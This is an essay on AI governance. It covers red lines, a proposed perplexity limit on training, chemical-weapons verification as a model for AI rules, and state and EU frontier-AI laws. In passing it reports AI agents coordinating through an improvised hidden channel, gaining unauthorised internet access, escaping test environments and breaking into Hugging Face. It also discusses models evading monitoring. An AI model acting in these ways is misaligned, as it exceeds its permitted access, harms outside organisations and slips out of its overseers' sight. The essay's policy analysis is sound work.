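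One of the more exact lines that Segerie proposed, taken from OpenAI's own safety framework, does better. OpenAI would halt development until it had suitable safeguards if AI produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept doing so for several months. METR estimated the speedup at Anthropic to be about twofold, with 1.3 to 3 plausible. Inspectors who disagreed within that range could still agree that Anthropic was some way from a similar fivefold line. They could not have agreed on whether it had crossed a twofold line, like Anthropic's own threshold. Inspectors can easily agree when a developer is far from a line, but their agreement matters most when the developer gets close to it.

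The organisers have since held six workshops in five countries, and they report that the same six subjects came up at every one, including weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks. This shows agreement about what to worry about, but an inspector would still need to know what to measure.

### What experts proposed, and what stopped them

One of those workshops was at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the law held in London on 4 December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the closed session, in which 76 experts from 16 countries tried to identify red lines and work out how to enforce them. Their proposals gained support but not full consensus.

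Some were specific enough to inspect:

- Advanced models may not have direct access to the hardware they run on, or to large financial or cloud computing services.
- Models may not update their own weights while in use.
- Models may not coordinate with other AI systems through hidden channels.
- AI may recommend actions in critical infrastructure but may not carry them out without a human.

An inspector could check compliance with the ban on hardware access by reading a system's permissions, without a theory of why the model is dangerous. Participants warned that a capable model might get around the ban by gaining access through its hosting environment or by persuading a person to act for it.

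The ban on hidden coordination looks prescient, because OpenAI's agents improvised a message board about six months later. Inspectors might still have disagreed about whether the ban applied, since a channel that OpenAI's staff had noticed was arguably no longer hidden.

A proposed ban on any answer that could help someone develop weapons is too absolute to enforce. The participants themselves noted that no safeguard can block every clever prompt, so every capable model would violate the ban. Regulators would have to turn it into a test that developers can pass, such as a rule that expert testers must fail to get dangerous help within 100 hours.

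Other obstacles were harder to solve through better drafting. Participants observed that AI was already helping to improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement would be arbitrary and contentious. They thought it would always be difficult to verify whether a human overseer was exercising judgement or "rubber-stamping". Better algorithms would undermine limits on computation, and governments would probably claim exemptions for national security. Many feared that red lines without technical verification would be purely symbolic. As one remedy, participants discussed having governments set the acceptable level of risk and license independent bodies to check models against it. Developers would risk losing their operating licences.

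AI researchers have similar doubts. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The group included academics and current and former employees of frontier companies. Twenty named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed over whether red lines were a good response, and even supporters of red lines saw problems with them.

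Field and colleagues call the main difficulty the specification problem. A phrase such as "autonomous self-improvement" captures the danger but is hard to measure, while a model can pass or fail an easily measured benchmark for reasons that have little to do with the danger. One interviewee, a forecasting researcher, described this conflict between agreement and relevance by saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it.

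The interviewees also worried that a red line set too early could block useful work, and that one set too late would not help when people needed it. A researcher at a frontier company expected that any threshold chosen then would look silly in hindsight. Another called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Some people want red lines for this reason. A rule that allows no discretion leads to crude mistakes, but nobody can be talked into waiving it.

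Nearly all the interviewees favoured transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. Interviewees suggested compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and more visibility into the models companies use internally. Transparency alone doesn't stop a company from crossing a red line, but a government would need the same information to enforce one. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use. A red line that applied only at release would not cover those systems.

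The study can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues did not randomly select the 182 people they invited. An AI model sorted the interviewees into camps, and nobody calculated how well two human coders would have agreed. The questions also concerned automated research, one of the hardest dangers to specify. The same people might have found it easier to define a red line for nuclear launch.

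### What twenty jurisdictions have banned

Legislatures have mostly avoided the specification problem by banning uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and territories and the European Union, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They left out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. They found nearly four times as many prohibitions on how people use a system as on its capabilities.

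Schwab and colleagues match each kind of prohibition to a way of enforcing it. Capability bans require testing the model in advance, use bans require policing conduct, and outcome bans depend on incident reports and liability. They conclude that because there are so few capability bans, enforcement "waits on harm".

That is true of a ban on using AI to make a weapon, since police usually learn of the crime late. It is less true of uses that require an official decision, such as putting AI in charge of a power grid, because a regulator could forbid them or discover them beforehand. Schwab and colleagues excluded defence and national security, where many of the rules are secret, so their count does not cover nuclear command.

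Most of these governments couldn't enforce a capability ban if they passed one. Outside the European Union, none of the 20 legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Governments have set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none of those bodies has the power to act on what it finds. Only 22% of the provisions in the study are in binding law. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close these gaps at home before there is international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. But these countries host no frontier developer, so their inspectors would need cooperation from companies based elsewhere.

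### OpenAI's proposal to measure limits by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a numerical red line. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as confidence in those safeguards grew.

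To calculate perplexity, a tester feeds the model a text one token at a time and records the probability p that the model had given to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. This means it is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers agree not to go below.

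*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of roughly 2, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to stop at a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning.

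A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a cap on computation. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train can build a stronger model without using more computation, but the improvement should show up as lower perplexity. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity to computation alone for this reason.

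Inspectors could agree on the number only after some adjustments. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 180. Their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67, so only the second would break a rule against losses below 0.70. Dividing by letters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was not hard. Everyone would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of the training data.

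The measure is weaker on relevance because it ignores everything that happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and successful actions. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the later model was far more capable. A limit set just above GPT-4's figure in 2023 would have allowed almost all of that progress.

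Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

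Kaplan also argued that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to mix 10% random noise into a model's predictions during the test. That raises the loss by up to 0.105, enough to make a model at 0.65 look like one at 0.75. An auditor who could read the code would catch this quickly. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would notice the worst tricks, but they expect it will sometimes be unclear whether a change to the training method counts as gaming.

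Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. OpenAI gave a similar partial explanation for the July 2026 break-in.

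He also proposed tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures track the danger more directly, but inspectors would find it harder to agree on them. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could estimate the research speedup only roughly. A model that is good at evading monitoring may also be good at hiding that ability in a test. Kaplan's criticisms are sound, though his company also had a stake, since its models would have looked closer to any limit on loss per token.

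Larsen and colleagues, who want AI development to slow down, also object that under most limits of this kind, developers would keep discovering better training methods while being unable to use them in larger models. Capabilities could then jump if someone stole the methods or a company broke the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would limit research on training methods as well.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, a condition Pachocki did not specify. They consider the measure harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, and developers could improve it over time. This is the right comparison for critics of process rules to make, because a flawed number that an auditor can recalculate leaves a developer less room for gaming than a document that only experts can judge. That holds as long as nobody treats the number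 as a complete measure of safety.

### How the ban on chemical weapons became checkable

The ban on chemical weapons is one of the treaties that the Global Call's organisers cite as precedents, and it is especially useful because its first version was nearly impossible to check. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using chemical weapons in war. Countries could still make and store them, and the protocol created no inspectors, so the first visible violation would be an attack.

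The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans making and keeping chemical weapons. Under its main definition, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. On its own, this definition would fail the agreement test, because a factory can use the same compound to make ink or mustard gas.

The negotiators therefore backed the broad ban with lists of chemicals and quantities. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, and only for purposes such as medical research. It must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain industrial chemicals, such as phosgene, and inspectors may visit the larger plants. Inspectors can measure the amount of a chemical without having to judge anyone's intentions. The Global Call's organisers report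 that the convention's verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

"Declared" is an important qualification. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a large stockpile, but investigators from the same body later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Even so, the lists and inspections made a great difference. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has a similarly broad ban but no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme while it was a member.

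An AI agreement could copy this structure by pairing a broad ban on helping people build weapons of mass destruction with a list of things inspectors can measure, such as test results, system permissions, computation and perplexity. A technical body of the kind Segerie suggested would maintain the list. No item would have to track the danger perfectly, because the ban would still cover whatever the list missed.

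AI red lines would be harder to inspect for than chemical weapons, since a thief can copy a model in hours and leave the original in place. A list of AI red lines would also go out of date faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. A tonne of a chemical ingredient makes about as much nerve agent now as it did in 1997, while the same amount of computation trains a better model every year. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that was not on the convention's lists, and member states did not add it until November 2019. Those 20 months are longer than the roughly one year OpenAI took to get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

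## How current AI laws combine process duties with fixed limits

The main AI laws of 2025 and 2026 mostly require developers to manage their own risks and describe how. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds some fixed limits and a duty to reduce risk. No government has yet combined a broad ban on AI catastrophes with a list of limits that inspectors can measure.

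| Duty | Kind of rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework and follow it | Process | California, New York, Illinois; EU through a voluntary code |
| Summarise risk assessments when releasing a model | Process | California, New York, Illinois |
| Report serious incidents | Process | All four |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Process | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Fixed limit on statements | California, New York, Illinois |
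| File ownership and contact details before operating | Fixed limit on paperwork | New York, Illinois |
| Mitigate "systemic" risks and keep cybersecurity adequate | Outcome, with no stated level | EU |
| Avoid listed practices such as social scoring | Fixed limit on uses | EU |

Current AI laws contain almost no method rules. The closest is the EU's requirement that developers of the most powerful models evaluate them partly through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

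### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks from using models internally. They must follow the framework and review it every year.

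The statute's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. But the definition mainly determines what developers must assess and report, and the statute doesn't prohibit them from creating a catastrophic risk, however large.

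The developer therefore sets the acceptable level. Suppose one developer's framework allows it to release a model unless it triples a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, while another's allows an increase of at most 10%. If the first releases a model that doubles the chance and the second releases one that raises it by 12%, only the second has broken the law, even though its model is much less dangerous.

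The second developer could have avoided the violation by changing its framework first. A developer has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it, so this one could have raised its limit on Monday and released the model on Tuesday. No official would have to find the justification convincing.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. A lawsuit could still hurt a company's reputation much more than the fine would.

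The 10²⁶ threshold determines which models the law covers, and it may already be out of date. According to Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. If he is counting all later training, as the statute requires, Anthropic would not have to publish a risk summary under SB 53 when it releases such a model. A July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis (2025). The enacted law only requires the state's technology department to recommend new definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature would have to adopt them.

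### How much "trust but verify" verifies

Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "trust but verify" law, using a phrase from an earlier California policy report. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management, and government bodies can then verify their claims about it.

SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. Developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. They also send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Safety staff may report dangers to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. But the law creates no inspectors and gives the office no power to test a model or order an audit. The attorney general can sue a developer for violating its framework, but only after learning of the violation.

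Singer and colleagues call the law a first step. They want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They expect early decisions, such as how detailed frameworks must be, to shape the state's approach for years. The level of detail matters a great deal because a vague framework is hard to verify even with perfect access.

One difficulty in building public expertise is that the state is recruiting from the same small group of people as the companies it oversees. One of the report's writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

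### The ban that New York removed

The first version of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE Act; State of New York, 2025), enacted in December 2025, limited the risk itself. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model's criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention.

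This was an outcome rule, and a court would have decided what was unreasonable. A developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could still have broken the law. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop the deployment, or sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The original act also required developers to report some precursors within 72 hours. These included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have qualified, and the unauthorised internet access its staff saw in May arguably would have too.

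New York replaced this text in 2026 with *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which drops the ban on unreasonable risk and defines a critical safety incident almost exactly as California does. It therefore has the same gap that let OpenAI's incident go unreported in California. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

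There are reasonable arguments for the change. Developers can comply more cheaply when states have similar rules, and nobody could have known in advance how much risk a court would consider unreasonable. But that uncertainty might also have made developers more careful, and the replacement sets no maximum level of risk.

The new version of New York's law is stricter than California's in smaller ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which gives officials some basis for rejecting a vague framework. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows. A new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law at the developers' expense and can add reporting and publication requirements. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

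Large developers will also need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a licence, though the statement mainly has to list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid charges, so a developer that didn't file for a year could owe $365,000 plus those charges.

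### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, but it also requires independent audits, which the California and New York laws do not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference between the three laws. The filing duty starts in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later.

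Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have experience with experts in frontier AI safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The audit report must assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

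These rules remove the most obvious incentive for auditors to be lenient, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The statute does not provide for random assignment of auditors or repeat checks, which were both part of the reform that reduced false reports in Gujarat. Even the agency and the attorney general appear entitled to only a redacted copy of the audit report, and METR's experience at Anthropic suggests redactions could remove much of the important evidence.

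The auditor mainly determines whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's framework and disclosure requirements. Since developers write their own frameworks, a developer that carefully follows a weak one should pass. The audit is more useful when a developer departs from its framework or interprets it in its own favor. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. But with annual audits, the auditor's decision might have come months after the release.

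### The EU's bans and its duties for powerful models

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain practices, including social scoring, most uses of AI to infer workers' emotions, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. A company cannot escape these bans by showing that its own assessment found little risk. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans mostly protect people's rights and safety in familiar settings, and none was written to prevent mass deaths from a frontier model.

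The Act deals with catastrophes by placing separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

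Developers can use the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that signs the safety chapter must consider risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer must set and explain criteria for how much of each risk is acceptable, and may not go ahead with a model that fails them. It must also give the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model.

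Under the EU AI Act, the developer proposes the acceptable level of risk, but the Commission can reject it. A developer that followed a weak framework could still violate the Act if it failed to mitigate the risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models itself, demand safeguards and restrict a model's sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

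However, the Act does not specify how low a systemic risk must be. Its strength depends on whether officials are willing to tell developers that their safeguards are inadequate, and whether courts support those officials.

The Commission may soon have to make that judgement. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The companies could argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If that argument succeeded, the Act's duty to mitigate risk would not cover some of developers' most dangerous work.

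### Does any law require adequate safety practices?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims that no law or current proposal requires a developer's practices to "adequately address the risks" of frontier AI. The statutes mostly support this claim for the United States.

| Law | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | If a developer faithfully follows a weak framework |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | It complies |
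| New York, original RAISE Act | A court | It could still break the law |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | The developer | It complies if its description is detailed enough |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | It complies and should pass its audit |
| EU, models with systemic risk | The developer, subject to the Commission | It could still break the law |
| EU, banned practices | The legislature | The framework makes no difference |

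ARI's claim would have been wrong about New York in December 2025. It is also too broad if it includes Europe, because the EU explicitly requires adequate cybersecurity and requires developers to mitigate systemic risks.

An attorney general might also find a minimum standard in the state laws. All three define a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and they penalise developers that fail to publish a compliant document. The attorney general could argue that a framework with no real safeguards does not meet that definition. That argument might succeed against a nearly empty document, but it would be much harder to make against a detailed framework whose only flaw is that its thresholds are too high.

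### Federal intervention and OpenAI's request

In 2026, officials sometimes acted without waiting for a statute. ARI reports that in June, federal officials effectively limited where Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme.

These interventions show that a government can stop a release before it has written detailed rules. Without them, though, developers don't know what standard to prepare for, and the public cannot tell whether officials are treating companies equally. ARI wants a clear legal procedure for restricting or pausing a deployment, and warns that penalties should not depend on "political whims".

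In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed that California extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It was the first major developer to request changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

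This would address the most obvious gap, since the July break-in clearly fits OpenAI's definition. The warning signs in May fit it less well, because an agent had reached the internet without permission but had not yet attacked anyone. Staff would have had to judge whether it could. A duty to report any escape from a test environment would depend less on their judgement.

The proposal would also affect competition. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, argues in the same article that such costs could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he adds that the safeguards may still be necessary. The risk to small companies is limited for now if the new duties apply only to developers above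 SB 53's revenue threshold.

### California's November plan

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including the idea of a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) outlines a plan for state AI rules. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the plan describes as an AI model designing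 its own successor without human input.

If the standards were strict enough, they would give California the kind of requirement that ARI found missing. A developer could no longer comply just by following its own weak framework, because the state would set the minimum.

The plan builds on two recent laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. An earlier version of SB 813 would also have created a state commission to develop and publish standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Auditors need such standards to judge whether a safeguard is good enough, rather than only whether the company used it.

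The recommendations are not yet law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Becerra said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Approval before release

A stricter design would bar developers from releasing a frontier model until a regulator approved it. In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may continue. The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration's control of new medicines.

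Firms have a reason to test properly when a regulator can refuse approval. They also run more tests, because the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than they would need to convince themselves. Drug companies also benefit from keeping the regulator's trust because they have future products to submit. Frontier AI developers would have a similar incentive because they release new models often.

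Requiring approval mainly addresses the fifth premise of the case for process rules, that firms will use their discretion well or that someone can check whether they do. It also narrows the information gap in the third premise, since a developer has to show its evidence to get permission. It does not solve the problem of rarity, because officials would still have no record of catastrophes from which to learn whether their approvals were right.

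Carpenter and Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier AI. One reason is that the product is hard to define. A drug regulator approves an identifiable molecule, but after an AI model is approved, its developer can retrain it or connect it to new tools, and other companies can build it into their own products. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes required a new application.

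Drug regulators also usually know which harms to look for and can estimate how often they occur. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has liver failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 1,000 on each patient's risk. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with AI, where it may be impossible to assign probabilities to the possible harms, and where a harm could spread beyond the product's users.

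Another condition is that the regulator can see when a firm runs a test. Companies in the United States need permission before they study a new drug in people, so they cannot easily hide a trial that went badly, but an AI developer can test a model privately. If a safety test is so noisy that a model has an even chance of passing, a developer that can run it three times and submit only the best result has an 88% chance of a pass. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to register tests in advance, or by running the tests itself.

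Requiring approval only for public releases would also miss dangerous work inside companies. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Long reviews could even widen the gap between public and internal models. If a developer finishes a new model every four months and each review takes six, it will have a newer model before officials approve the previous one.

Drug developers need permission before human trials as well as before sale. An AI regulator could similarly require approval before a developer used a powerful model widely inside the company or tested one with its safeguards off. That would slow some safety research, so the regulator would need to decide quickly on routine tests.

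Approval suits frontier AI better than medicine in one respect, the number of firms. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, and only about a dozen companies build frontier models. They expect that better tests and experience with other rules could overcome some of the problems with approval for AI, and they do not reject it. SB 53's required disclosures could provide some of that experience if they are detailed enough.

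### Process duties under an outside cap

A regulator could instead set one or more limits and let developers manage their own risks below them. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement is a version of this approach. The approach resembles the best arrangement in the delegation model.

A cap is compatible with the first three premises, that hazards are poorly understood, catastrophes are rare and developers know more than officials. It is a reason to doubt the fourth, that government therefore cannot write good outcome or method rules and should regulate how firms manage risk, because officials need less knowledge to set a crude limit than to write standards for every safeguard. A cap also makes the fifth premise less important, because a developer with a poor safety process can do less damage if it cannot exceed the limit.

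That holds only if the cap restricts the right thing. Under a literal reading of California's description, a developer could avoid the cap by having one employee approve each design, because the model would then be working with human input. A cap on the measured pace of AI research would be harder to evade this way. But inspectors could still disagree about whether a company close to the limit had exceeded it, as METR's wide range for Anthropic suggests.

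Authorizing officials to impose a cap is also weaker than setting one in law. Newsroom America quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI as saying that the California report includes a ban on recursive self-improvement, but the governor's summary describes only the authority to limit it. Officials would have to decide when to use that authority, relying largely on information from the developer. The legislature could instead write an initial limit into the law and let an agency loosen it when developers provide enough evidence.

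The proposed shutdown power depends on information too. In July 2026, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's public announcement to connect the intrusion to its own tests. Until then, an official with the power to shut down models would not have known which ones to stop. The power would also do little if an attacker had already copied a model and was running it elsewhere.

A legislature could combine the two designs by requiring approval only when a developer wants to exceed the cap. Officials would have far fewer applications to review than if every release needed approval, and could spend more time on each. Developers below the cap would still have the process duties that state laws already impose. Auditors would need a way to check whether developers were staying within the cap.
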